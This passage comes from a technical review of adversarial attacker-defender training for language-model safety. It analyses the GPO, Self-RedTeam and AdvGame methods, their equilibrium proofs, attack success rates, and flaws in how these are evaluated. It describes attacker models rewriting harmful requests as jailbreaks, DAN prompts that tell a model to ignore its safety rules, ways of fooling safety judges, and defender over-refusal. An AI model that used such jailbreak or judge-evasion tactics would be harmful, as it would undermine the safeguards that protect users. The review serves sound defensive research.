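Here $\mu$ is the attacker, which writes prompt $x$, and $\pi$ is the defender, which writes answer $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is high when the answer is safe. The diversity term $R_{\text{div}}(x)$ measures how different the prompt is from earlier ones, and $\beta_{\text{div}}$ sets its weight. The attacker lowers $J$ by writing prompts that draw unsafe answers and prompts that differ from earlier ones. The defender can affect only the safety reward, because the diversity term depends on the prompt alone.

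In round $t$, each player trains against the other's version from the round before:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\big\{\, J(\pi,\mu_{t-1}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}) \,\big\}$$

$$\mu_t = \arg\min_{\mu}\;\big\{\, J(\pi_{t-1},\mu) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{t-1}) \,\big\}$$

The KL terms discourage either player from changing too much in one round, and $\eta$ sets the strength of this penalty for the attacker. The published formula has a minus sign before the attacker's KL term, which would reward large changes and contradicts the paper's explanation, so it is probably a misprint. Both updates use PPO, the algorithm described in the previous section. Zheng and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of this loop converges, as discussed in the next section.

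The defender's update is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with two changes. The prompts come from the attacker instead of a fixed list, and the KL penalty compares the defender with its own previous version instead of a frozen original. This penalty limits how much the defender changes in each round but not in total, so over many rounds it could drift far from the original model. Under the exact solution given earlier, two rounds on the same prompt have the same effect as one round with half the penalty.

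Reinforcement learning also trains directly on the failures that MART's selection rule would discard. A low reward can make the defender less likely to produce a failure such as a forged letter, even if it has given no acceptable answer to the same prompt.

In practice, the attacker rewrites existing prompts, although the formulas describe it as writing them from scratch. Zheng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to rewrite hostile prompts from Anthropic's collection, and used the resulting 20,000 examples to teach the attacker to paraphrase. They then gave it 40,000 rewritten prompts as starting material for reinforcement learning. The attacker therefore starts from subjects that Anthropic's crowdworkers thought of, and reinforcement learning determines how far it moves away from them.

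### Paying the attacker for variety

An attacker rewarded only for eliciting unsafe answers has no incentive to write anything except its single best prompt. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an attacker without a diversity reward was given two separate questions, one about how LSD feels and one about bomb-making, and turned both into a question about disposing of a body. In one case the defender gave a safe but useless reply, saying it didn't understand the question.

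With the diversity reward, the attacker kept to the original subjects. It rewrote the LSD prompt as a question about combining drugs and the bomb-making prompt as a request for online forums. The defender declined to name any forums but suggested that anyone who wanted to learn more about bomb-making should seek professional instruction. The researchers consider the replies in this version more reasonable than simple refusals, but that is debatable for the bomb-making reply. These examples were selected, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was.

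The diversity reward is the average of two measures. One compares wording:

$$R_{\text{div}}^{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{n=1}^{5}\mathrm{SelfBLEU}_X(x,n)$$

$X$ is the set of all earlier attack prompts, and SelfBLEU measures how many sequences of $n$ words the new prompt shares with them. The other compares meaning:

$$R_{\text{div}}^{\text{Embedding}}(x) = -\sum_{x'\in X}\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

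The function $\phi$ is a sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the new prompt and an earlier one, and is close to 1 when they mean nearly the same thing. Each measure catches repetition that the other can miss. "How do I hide a corpse?" and "What is the best way to dispose of a body?" mean much the same but have few words in common. Two questions built on one template may share most of their words but ask about different crimes.

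As printed, the embedding formula sums the similarities instead of averaging them, so this term would grow with the number of earlier prompts and eventually outweigh the others. The researchers presumably normalised it in practice.

Suppose the attacker scores each prompt by adding the safety reward of the answer it gets to the prompt's average similarity to earlier prompts, and a lower total is better. A near-copy of an old attack with a reward of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.85 totals 0.95. A new idea with a reward of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.25 totals 0.65, so the attacker chooses the new idea.

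| Diversity weight | Near-copy | New idea | Attacker prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Near-copy |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.525 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | New idea |
| 5 | 4.35 | 1.65 | New idea |

The main experiments used a weight of 5. In this example, a difference of 0.2 in similarity would count as much as the whole range of the safety reward, from 0 to 1. With that much weight on variety, the attacker might write varied prompts that are no longer dangerous. Zheng and colleagues tried weights of 0, 1, 5 and 10 and found that a moderate weight produced the safest defender, although the defender did better than ordinary RLHF at every weight.

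### The grader and the number of rounds

The source of the reward affects how much the results can support, but Zheng and colleagues never state outright which source they used in the main experiments. They say that the safety probability they use as the reward often comes from Llama-Guard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, or from classifiers trained on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Their appendix also describes a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

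According to the appendix, Llama-Guard judged the answers in the evaluation, and an answer counted as unsafe if Llama-Guard gave that label a probability above 50 per cent. The appendix also defines "safe reward" as Llama-Guard's probability that an answer is safe, and the training curves plot a safe reward between 0 and 1, so Llama-Guard probably supplied the reward during training as well.

If so, the defender was trained on feedback from the same classifier that evaluated it, as in MART, where human ratings improved much less than the reward model's scores. Zheng and colleagues report no human check of safety. This problem would affect comparisons between GPO and RLHF less than comparisons with the supervised model, because all the reinforcement-learning methods would have had the same advantage. But a method that optimizes the same score more strongly could also gain more from the classifier's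 mistakes.

In each round of the game, the defender trained for 200 steps and then the attacker trained for 400. The paper doesn't give the number of rounds, but its training curves stop at 800 steps, which is enough for a defender phase, an attacker phase and another defender phase. If the curves cover the whole run, the defender first trained on prompts from an attacker that had learned only to paraphrase, and then on prompts from that attacker after one phase of reinforcement learning. This is about the least alternation that could count as co-training, and it can't show what would happen over ten or twenty rounds. The researchers gave RLHF the same total number of training steps, but didn't specify whether that total included the attacker's.

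### How much each ingredient helped

The defender was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Before any safety training, the researchers fine-tuned it on 53,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared online. They then tested four versions of it on prompts from four sources:

- Anthropic's collection, which also supplied the training prompts. The 2,000 test prompts were held out.
- BeaverTails, with 700 prompts on a wide range of sensitive topics.
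- ToxicChat, with 360 real user messages that had drawn inappropriate answers from an online demonstration of Vicuna, another chatbot.
- Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark from which the researchers took jailbreak prompts, meaning harmful requests rewritten to get past a model's safeguards. The test prompts used attack methods that were absent from training.

The table gives the ASR of each version, followed by the relative reductions that these rates imply.

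| | Anthropic | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Held-out jailbreak methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 30.18% | 34.22% | 37.50% | 23.44% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 10.89% | 8.28% | 24.06% | 16.67% |
| GPO | 9.27% | 7.81% | 21.88% | 15.36% |
| GPO with diversity | 4.54% | 3.44% | 14.37% | 10.42% |
| *Reduction from supervised tuning to RLHF* | 64% | 76% | 36% | 29% |
| *Reduction from RLHF to GPO with diversity* | 58% | 58% | 40% | 37% |

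Ordinary RLHF accounts for most of the improvement. It produces 75 per cent of the total drop between the supervised model and the best defender on Anthropic's prompts, and 84 per cent on BeaverTails. Its share is smaller on the less familiar tests, at 58 per cent on ToxicChat and 52 per cent on the held-out jailbreak methods.

The game without the diversity reward adds very little to this. Compared with RLHF, it prevents about three failures in 700 prompts on BeaverTails and eight in 360 on ToxicChat. On Anthropic's prompts it prevents 32 in 2,000, but a gap that large would appear about one time in eleven even if the two models were equally safe, if we treat their answers as independent samples. Training against a live opponent seems to help little when that opponent keeps repeating the same kind of attack. The improvement from adding the diversity reward is far too large to attribute to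 chance, at least on the Anthropic and BeaverTails prompts.

How well the improvement carries over to unfamiliar prompts depends partly on how we measure it. GPO with diversity produces 58 per cent fewer failures than RLHF on both Anthropic's prompts and BeaverTails, but only 40 per cent fewer on ToxicChat and 37 per cent fewer on the jailbreak set, the two unfamiliar sets. In percentage points, the largest reduction is on ToxicChat, at 9.7 points, compared with 6.4 on Anthropic's prompts, 6.3 on the jailbreak set and 4.8 on BeaverTails. RLHF loses more of its effect on the unfamiliar sets than GPO with diversity does. Its own relative reduction in failures falls from between 64 and 76 per cent on the first two sets to between 29 and 36 per cent on the unfamiliar ones.

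The smaller test sets make these comparisons rough. The paper gives no error bars, but they can be estimated from the sample sizes. The 95 per cent interval for the relative gain over RLHF is about 47 to 67 per cent on Anthropic's prompts and 18 to 56 per cent on ToxicChat. The jailbreak percentages are consistent with a test set of 384 prompts, which would give an interval of 10 to 57 per cent. The gain is plausibly smaller on unfamiliar prompts, but chance could explain much of the difference. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which could be considerable.

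Zheng and colleagues classify BeaverTails as out-of-distribution because it comes from a different source, yet the best defender fails on it less often than on Anthropic's prompts. A new source therefore doesn't guarantee a harder test. ToxicChat may be harder because its prompts had already worked against Vicuna, and the researchers followed Vicuna's recipe when they made their supervised model. The test thus selects for weaknesses the defender likely had at the start. Even after the full training, about one in seven of these prompts still worked.

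The jailbreak experiment used a slightly different procedure. The researchers first taught the attacker to rewrite ordinary harmful requests as jailbreaks, using about 2,200 examples, and then tested the defender on other jailbreak methods. They don't say whether the RLHF model also trained on jailbreak prompts. If it didn't, some of GPO's advantage might come simply from training on jailbreaks. But the version without diversity trained with the same kind of attacker and had almost the same ASR as RLHF, so exposure to jailbreaks alone can't explain much of the advantage.

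### Stronger attackers and cheaper defences

The game also changed the attacker. Zheng and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna and their own RLHF defender. The attacker rewrote the test prompts, and the table shows its average ASR when it started from Anthropic's prompts. A higher diversity score means the rewritten prompts have less in common.

| Attacker | ASR | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
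| Original prompts, not rewritten | 15.88% | 0.91 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | 37.72% | 0.52 |
| The same, with diversity reward | 33.60% | 0.88 |
| GPO | 45.06% | 0.52 |
| GPO with diversity | 48.57% | 0.70 |

When the defender stayed fixed, the diversity reward made the attacker's prompts more varied but less successful. In the game, where the defender also trained, the reward made them both more varied and more successful. Zheng and colleagues think the fixed defender may have been too easy a target, so the attacker never had to find prompts that were both varied and successful.

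Without diversity, the game raised the attacker's ASR from about 38 to 45 per cent, but its defender was hardly safer than the RLHF one. This matches the GCG result in MART. A more successful attacker doesn't necessarily produce better training prompts, and in both experiments the weaker training results came from attacks that were too similar.

Methods that need much less compute did surprisingly well in the same tests. In-context defence puts examples of refusals in front of the user's prompt. Its ASR was 11.32 per cent on Anthropic's prompts, 9.11 on BeaverTails and 23.75 on ToxicChat, about the same as RLHF on all three. SafeDecoding changes how the model picks its words to make safety disclaimers more likely. Its ASRs were 7.76, 6.92 and 18.06 per cent, lower on every set than GPO without the diversity reward, and only GPO with that reward did better. Zheng and colleagues tested these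 methods on safety alone, so the methods' effect on harmless requests is unknown.

MT-Bench, a set of demanding questions that test conversation and instruction-following, gives a partial check on the trained models' usefulness. GPT-4 graded the answers. The supervised model scored 5.82, RLHF 6.11, GPO 6.02 and GPO with diversity 6.22, so safety training didn't noticeably reduce the quality of ordinary conversation. But the models weren't tested on harmless questions that sound harmful, so some of the fall in ASR may come from over-refusal.

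Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *MTSA* that MART and GPO both train only on single exchanges, whereas a real attacker can hide a harmful aim by spreading it over several messages. They extend the loop to conversations of up to five turns and score each reply by how the rest of the conversation turns out.

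## What do the convergence proofs guarantee?

Zheng and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GPO's loop, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, converges to an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues, who built Self-RedTeam, prove that a defender at equilibrium in this kind of training responds safely to every possible prompt. These theorems don't show that safety training carries over to untried prompts, because both proofs assume away the difference between prompts used in training and all the others.

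### A game with two prompts

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a single number describes the result for both. Here that number is the reward model's score, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. Suppose the attacker can send only two prompts and the defender can give only two responses, with these scores:

| Prompt | Write the letter | Refuse |
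|---|---|---|
| Forge a reference from a landlord I never had | −1 | 0 |
| Ask my real former landlord for a reference | +1 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. At equilibrium in this game, the attacker always asks for the forgery and the defender always refuses, so the score is 0. The defender would lose a point by forging the letter, and the attacker can't lower the score by switching to the honest request.

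The Nash gap measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\mu) - \min_{\mu'} J(\pi,\mu')$$

Here $J(\pi,\mu)$ is the average score when defender $\pi$ plays attacker $\mu$. The first term is the best score any defender could get against this attacker, and the second is the lowest score this defender could get against any attacker. Suppose the attacker picks one of the two prompts at random, and the defender forges the reference 30 per cent of the time when asked but always writes the honest letter. The average score is 0.35. A defender that never forged would score 0.5 against this attacker, and an attacker that always asked for the forgery would lower this defender's score to −0.3, so the gap is 0.8. At an equilibrium the gap is zero.

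### How quickly the gap closes

Zheng and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the gap is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so halving this limit takes four times as many rounds. Adding the two bounds in their appendix gives the constant:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi_T,\hat\mu_T) \le R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}}\left(\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{X}|}+\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{Y}|}\right)$$

The hats mark policies averaged over all $T$ rounds. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward, and $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses.

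The proof relies on regret, which is how much worse a player has done, on average, than it would have with the best single policy in hindsight. In each round, the defender's update reweights every response by $e^{R/\beta}$, as described earlier, and the attacker's update shifts probability towards low-scoring prompts in the same way. If the KL penalties grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, both players' regret shrinks towards zero. In a zero-sum game, this makes their averaged policies approach an equilibrium.

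If the defender in the two-prompt game starts by forging the reference half the time, the averaged defender forges it 5.6 per cent of the time after 100 rounds and 2.9 per cent after 400.

Convergence could be much slower for a language model because the numbers of possible prompts and responses are enormous. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore the diversity term, the gap can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, prompts of 50 tokens and responses of 512 tokens, the maximum in GPO's experiments, that takes about 18,000 rounds, and GPO's training curves cover less than two. Real training may converge faster than this worst case, but the theorem provides no evidence that such a short run gets close to equilibrium.

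The experiments also differ from the theorem's conditions in other ways:

| Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Each player finds its exact best policy in every round | The defender trains for 200 PPO steps and the attacker for 400 |
| Both players start with uniform policies, which make every possible text equally likely | The defender starts as a fine-tuned chat model and the attacker as a paraphraser |
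| The result is the average of all rounds' policies | The result is the final policies |
| The diversity reward for a given prompt stays the same | The diversity reward depends on all earlier attack prompts, so it changes during training |

Using final policies instead of averaged ones probably matters least. The defender sees the prompt before it responds, so its best response doesn't depend on what else the attacker might send. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the players' strategies can cycle forever while only their averages settle. In the two-prompt game, the final defender after 100 rounds forges the reference only about once in 130,000 tries. The averaged defender does so much more often because it includes the early rounds.

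Starting from a chat model can help or hurt. If the model already gives a top-scoring response to every prompt at least once in a thousand tries, the 18,000 rounds fall to about 1,300. But if it never gives such a response to some prompt, the updates can't introduce one. Likewise, the updates can't introduce a prompt that the attacker never writes at the start.

The condition of exact optimisation is the most serious, because it removes the question of transfer altogether.

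### Why a defender at equilibrium is safe

Liu and colleagues use scores from −1 to 1. An unsafe response gets −1 and a safe one gets at least 0. A plain refusal gets exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. Their theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt scores at least 0. They prove it by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender responds unsafely to some prompt.
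2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is also −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against any attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching to refusals, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

Similar reasoning applies near an equilibrium. If refusals score 0 and the Nash gap is 0.05, the defender's average score on any prompt is at least −0.05, so the defender in the two-prompt game forges the reference at most 5 per cent of the time.

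The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. Real defenders vary their responses, and for them the proof shows only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose a third prompt requests a reference from an invented employer. The defender can forge it, which scores −1, or offer help with an honest application, which scores 0.7. If it forges the reference 40 per cent of the time, its average score is 0.02. The attacker does better with the landlord forgery, where the score is 0, so it never sends the employer prompt, and failing on that prompt doesn't lower the defender's overall score. This is an exact equilibrium, even though the defender would forge the employer reference 40 per cent of the time.

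Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium. In the two-prompt game, the attacker never sends the honest request, so a defender that refuses it incurs no penalty.

Self-RedTeam's training reward avoids both problems. The defender can earn the top score, $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$, on every prompt by refusing harmful requests and giving harmless answers to the rest. If the defender's average score were lower on any prompt, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. At equilibrium, the defender must therefore respond correctly to every prompt every time, according to the classifier's labels. This guarantee is stronger than the published theorem, but the equilibrium is harder to reach, since a defender that fails on one prompt once in a thousand tries has not reached it.

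### The extra terms in the reward

In Appendix B.1, Liu and colleagues explain that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one. The theorem also covers only the rewards for harm and refusal. In practice, the attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the intent of the original request, and both players earn one for using the required format. Neither bonus reduces the other player's reward, so the full game isn't zero-sum.

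The researchers suggest treating these bonuses as approximations of rules about which policies each player may use. If the penalties for breaking the rules were infinitely large, the game would be zero-sum again, and the defender would be safe against any attacker that obeyed them. They say that large but finite penalties give a result close to the equilibrium of that zero-sum game, with a bounded error, but they don't calculate the error for the penalties they used.

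The argument has a small flaw. The rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests, yet the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything. Replacing this defender with one that refuses only harmful requests and gives harmless answers to the rest easily fixes the proof.

To show that the penalties are strong enough, Liu and colleagues note that the defender's responses became nearly 100 per cent harmless during training. But a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks also became almost perfectly harmless, a result they attribute to overfitting. A high score in training is therefore weak evidence of an equilibrium. Their largest trained model still responded harmfully to 37 per cent of the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied the starting requests.

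### When the reward model is wrong

In both theorems, the reward model alone determines what counts as a good response. Suppose it likes the forged reference's fluent, courteous style and scores it +0.5 instead of −1:

| Prompt | Write the letter | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Forge a reference from a landlord I never had | **+0.5** | 0 |
| Ask my real former landlord for a reference | +1 | 0 |

At the new equilibrium, the attacker prompts for the forgery and the defender always produces it. The Nash gap is zero and the response scores above 0, so both theorems still hold. A defender that initially refused would learn to produce the forgery, and further training would only reinforce this behavior.

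Co-training tends to steer the attacker away from prompts where the reward model overrates harmful responses, because the attacker earns its reward by finding low scores. If other prompts in the game scored 0, it would send those instead of the landlord forgery. The attacker is therefore unlikely to expose the reward model's mistake. A later section covers how often reward models make such mistakes.

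### Is safety really a zero-sum game?

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker in a zero-sum game can win without making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. The attacker wins whenever the defender scores badly, so it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which neither answers a harmless request usefully nor steers a harmful one towards safe information. Paulus and colleagues therefore expect training on such a game to miss the equilibrium and produce a weak defender.

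AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A gibberish reply counts as neither, so the attacker earns no reward for provoking one.

How far this objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on its classifier. If the classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the defender gets the full reward for answering a harmless request with gibberish. Gibberish in response to a harmful request then earns the attacker more than a refusal would but less than a harmful answer would, so the attacker has some incentive to provoke gibberish and a stronger one to provoke harmful answers. Comparing the two systems' results can't settle the dispute, because AdvGame also uses a different judge and separate networks for attacker and defender.

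The separate networks also matter for the theory. The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can change its policy while the other's stays the same. Self-RedTeam uses one network for both roles, so an update that improves the attacker may also change the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that sharing a network mixes up the two objectives and can lead to poor outcomes, such as an attacker that refuses to write attacks.

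AdvGame still has an equilibrium without the zero-sum assumption. The defender's best policy for a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so Paulus and colleagues can work out the best defender one prompt at a time and then find the best attacker against it. The KL penalties make both solutions unique, but they tie the defender to a fixed reference model, so it never becomes perfectly safe. In the earlier landlord example, even the best possible defender occasionally forged the letter. GPO avoids this limit because it penalises only changes since the previous round.

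### No prompt is unseen in these proofs

GPO's proof has the same structure. The exact update improves the defender's response to every prompt in every round, including prompts that the attacker almost never sends. In the idealised game, a fixed attacker would be enough to make the defender safe, provided it sent every possible prompt at least occasionally. Liu and colleagues, however, write that holding either player fixed removes the safety guarantee.

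Real attackers can send only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Safety on all other prompts depends on how training on one prompt changes the network's responses to others. The proofs leave this out because they assume the defender can choose its response to each prompt separately, as if from a lookup table. In such a table, learning to refuse the landlord forgery has no effect on requests for a reference from an invented employer. In a neural network, it may make the defender refuse those requests too, or refuse honest requests for references, and neither theorem can predict which.

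Liu and colleagues' proof also assumes an attacker that can switch to any prompt on which the defender fails, but the attackers in GPO and Self-RedTeam rewrite existing requests. If neither the original requests nor the training leads an attacker to a prompt on which the defender fails, both players can stop improving with that failure uncorrected.

Jaques, who co-created Self-RedTeam, claims in the 2025 talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* that co-training forces the attacker to "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". The theorem doesn't imply this, because in the two-prompt game the equilibrium attacker sends the same prompt forever. GPO's diversity reward is meant to prevent such repetition. Zheng and colleagues prove that their convergence rate still holds with a simplified version of that reward, under the extra assumption that the probability of any prompt still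 in use stays above a fixed minimum.

In experiments, Self-RedTeam produced more varied attacks than an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics, then calculated an effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones. It was 4.6 for Self-RedTeam and 1.9 for the other attacker. This is a clear improvement, but it is far from covering every kind of attack.

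Liu and colleagues present their theorem as motivation for the method and acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Jaques is also cautious at one point, saying the game is "at least pointing us in the right direction". The theorem supports this narrower claim if the reward model's scores are accurate, but only experiments can show how a trained defender responds to prompts it wasn't trained on.

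## What would show that an improvement carries over to unseen prompts?

A prompt can be new to a defender in several ways. If training included a request to forge a landlord's reference, a test prompt might ask for the same forgery in other words, ask for help with a different crime, or hide the forgery inside a short story. A defender that handles one of these may fail on the others. A low ASR on "unseen prompts" therefore means little until we know how they differed from the training prompts.

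### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

In the weakest test, researchers set aside part of a prompt collection before training, as Zheng and colleagues did with Anthropic's prompts, and later evaluate the defender on it. Passing shows that the defender has learned more than the particular sentences it was trained on, but little else, because both parts of the collection share topics, style and often writers.

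A harder test is to leave a whole topic of harm, such as fraud, out of training and then test the defender on it. If the defender improves, it has learned something broader than a list of forbidden subjects. However, the topic is new only to this stage of training, because most chat models have already had some safety training that probably covered it. The relevant result is therefore the change from the starting model on the same prompts.

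The next test uses attack methods that were absent from training. The topics may be familiar, but the prompts disguise them in new ways. Passing this test supports the claim that the defender recognises a harmful request behind an unfamiliar disguise.

In the fourth test, a different attacker model writes the prompts. A co-trained defender has trained against a single attacker and may have learned to resist only that attacker's tactics. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker came to present almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel. A defender that also holds up against a different attacker has learned to resist more than the main tactic it saw in training.

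The strongest test uses an adaptive attacker, which uses the trained defender's replies to keep searching for prompts that make it fail. Passing shows that a particular attacker found few failures in a given number of tries, but a better attacker or a longer search might find more. Paulus and colleagues ran three such attacks on defenders they had already tested with fixed prompts, and the attacks generally succeeded more often than the fixed prompts had.

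This order is only a rule of thumb. A weak adaptive attacker may find fewer failures than a well-chosen list of fixed prompts, and prompts from a new source can be easier than those from the old one, as BeaverTails was for Zheng and colleagues' best defender. It helps to change one feature of the prompts at a time. Suppose a defender fails on 30 per cent of every kind of prompt before training. Afterwards it fails on 3 per cent when topic and method are both familiar, 5 per cent when only the topic is new, and 20 per cent when only the method is new. The training has carried over well to new topics but poorly to new methods, which an average over a mixed test set would hide.

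### The usual test sets

Papers on safety training mostly draw on the same few public test sets.

| Test set | Contents | What it usually tests |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain | About 320 harmful text requests | New prompts or topics |
| HarmBench, attacked | 1,500 ready-made attacks from 15 methods | New attack methods |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial part | Harmful and harmless requests, rewritten with tactics from real chatbot conversations | New attack methods, and over-refusal |
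| DAN ("Do Anything Now") | 300 prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules | New attack methods |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 items, harmful and harmless, plain and rewritten | New prompts and attack methods |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests, with answers scored from 0 to 1 | New prompts or topics |
| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, and 200 harmful ones | Over-refusal |

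None of these sets can test a defender against an adaptive attacker, because their prompts were fixed before the defender existed. Even the attacked HarmBench prompts that Liu and colleagues used come from attacks on older models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. Researchers can make a set of plain requests harder by applying their own attacks. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), for instance, tested models on StrongREJECT's requests both as written and after rewriting with two attack methods.

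Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced *HarmBench* to make results comparable. They counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work. They also found that the permitted length of an answer could change the ASR by up to 30 per cent under older scoring methods, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. The collection has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text form, divided into a validation set and a test set. According to Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, the test set has 159 standard requests. These make up half of its text requests, and the other half ask for copyrighted material or refer to a supplied document. A defender can therefore lower its ASR on HarmBench by refusing to reproduce song lyrics, without getting better at resisting requests about weapons.

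A test set's place in the order also depends on the defender's training data. Liu et al. and Paulus et al. took their training requests from the plain part of WildJailbreak, so its adversarial part tests their defenders on familiar kinds of topics in new disguises. Bullwinkel et al. took their harmful requests from the older AdvBench, so for their defender, WildJailbreak's harmful prompts also come from a new source.

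### When the test resembles the training data

A low ASR may reflect training on the test prompts, or on similar ones, rather than an improvement that carries over to unseen prompts. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on HarmBench's test behaviours or on any with the same meaning, but they modelled the 200 standard behaviours on existing datasets, including AdvBench. A defender trained on AdvBench may therefore have already trained on prompts similar to HarmBench's.

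The test sets are also related to one another. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, describes a DAN test that combines jailbreak templates with harmful behaviours from HarmBench, so a defender that improves on both the DAN test and HarmBench has been tested twice on some of the same topics. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak are similarly linked. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for safety testing, traces WildGuardTest's rewritten harmless prompts to WildTeaming, the system that produced WildJailbreak's disguises.

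Researchers can check for overlap by searching the training data for near-copies of each test prompt, comparing meaning as well as wording. They can then report the ASR on only the test prompts that have no near-copies. For example, a defender that fails on 15 of 320 test prompts has an ASR of 4.7 per cent. If 100 of the 320 have near-copies in the training data and the defender fails on only one of those, it fails on 14 of the remaining 220, an ASR of 6.4 per cent.

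### When the defender refuses more of everything

Over-refusal can also lower the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose training raises a defender's refusal rate from 70 to 95 per cent on harmful prompts and from 5 to 30 per cent on similar harmless ones. The defender gives fewer harmful answers, but the gap between the two rates is 65 points both before and after training, so there is no sign that it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

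XSTest is the usual check for over-refusal, but Liu and colleagues note that it may have become too easy for the best models. Its harmless prompts are also plain, whereas many test attacks are long and elaborate. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another family of open models, includes results for a model that responded safely to 99.6 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts but scored only 5.7 per cent on its harmless ones. The same model scored 87.9 per cent on XSTest, so XSTest alone would have missed most of the problem.

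The harmless test prompts need to use the same disguises as the harmful ones. If an attack hides a request for a forged reference in a short story, the matching harmless prompt hides a request for an honest reference in one. A defender that refuses both has probably learned to avoid the story format.

### When the judge is wrong

The third rival explanation is that the judge misses harmful answers. False alarms distort the ASR too. If $t$ is the true ASR, $m$ the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and $f$ the share of safe answers that it flags, then

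$$\text{measured ASR} = t(1-m) + (1-t)f$$

Suppose a defender has a true ASR of 2 per cent, and the judge misses 10 per cent of harmful answers and flags 3 per cent of safe ones. The judge correctly flags answers to 1.8 per cent of the prompts and wrongly flags answers to another 2.9 per cent. The measured ASR is therefore 4.7 per cent, and more than 60 per cent of the reported failures are false alarms.

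| True ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 4.7% |
| 6% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 29.1% |

With this judge, a perfectly safe defender would appear to fail 3 per cent of the time. These false alarms have little effect when the ASR is high, but they account for most of the measured failures when it is low, as it is for the best defenders. They also make progress look smaller than it is. If the true ASR fell from 30 to 2 per cent, a 93 per cent reduction, the ASR measured with this judge would fall by only 84 per cent.

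Solving the formula for $t$ gives a corrected estimate:

$$t = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{1-m-f}$$

The correction is accurate only if the judge's error rates are accurate. For a measured attack success rate of 4.7 per cent, it estimates a true rate of 3.1 per cent if the judge flags 2 per cent of safe answers, but 0.8 per cent if the judge flags 4 per cent.

A judge's error rates on ordinary answers may not apply to a trained defender, because training can change how the defender's answers look. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful, and then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels, but the judges were less consistent. When the answers read like stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 36 per cent of the harmful ones,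 up from 12 per cent, and flagged 14 per cent of the safe ones, down from 22 per cent. At those rates, a defender that switched to a narrative style would appear to cut its ASR from 35 to 24 per cent, even if its true ASR stayed at 20 per cent.

Adding harmless text reduced the judges' accuracy more. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, missed every harmful answer when the researchers surrounded it with harmless material. They did this to fool the judge, but a safety-trained defender might do something similar by accident if it surrounds a partly harmful answer with warnings and safe alternatives. Each error rate is based on only 50 answers, so the figures are rough, but a rise from 2 to 100 per cent is far too large to be chance.

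A larger study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), reached a bleaker conclusion using human labels for about 6,600 answers that four language models gave to HarmBench requests, most of them under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four common judges matched the human labels little more than half the time. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't fix this.

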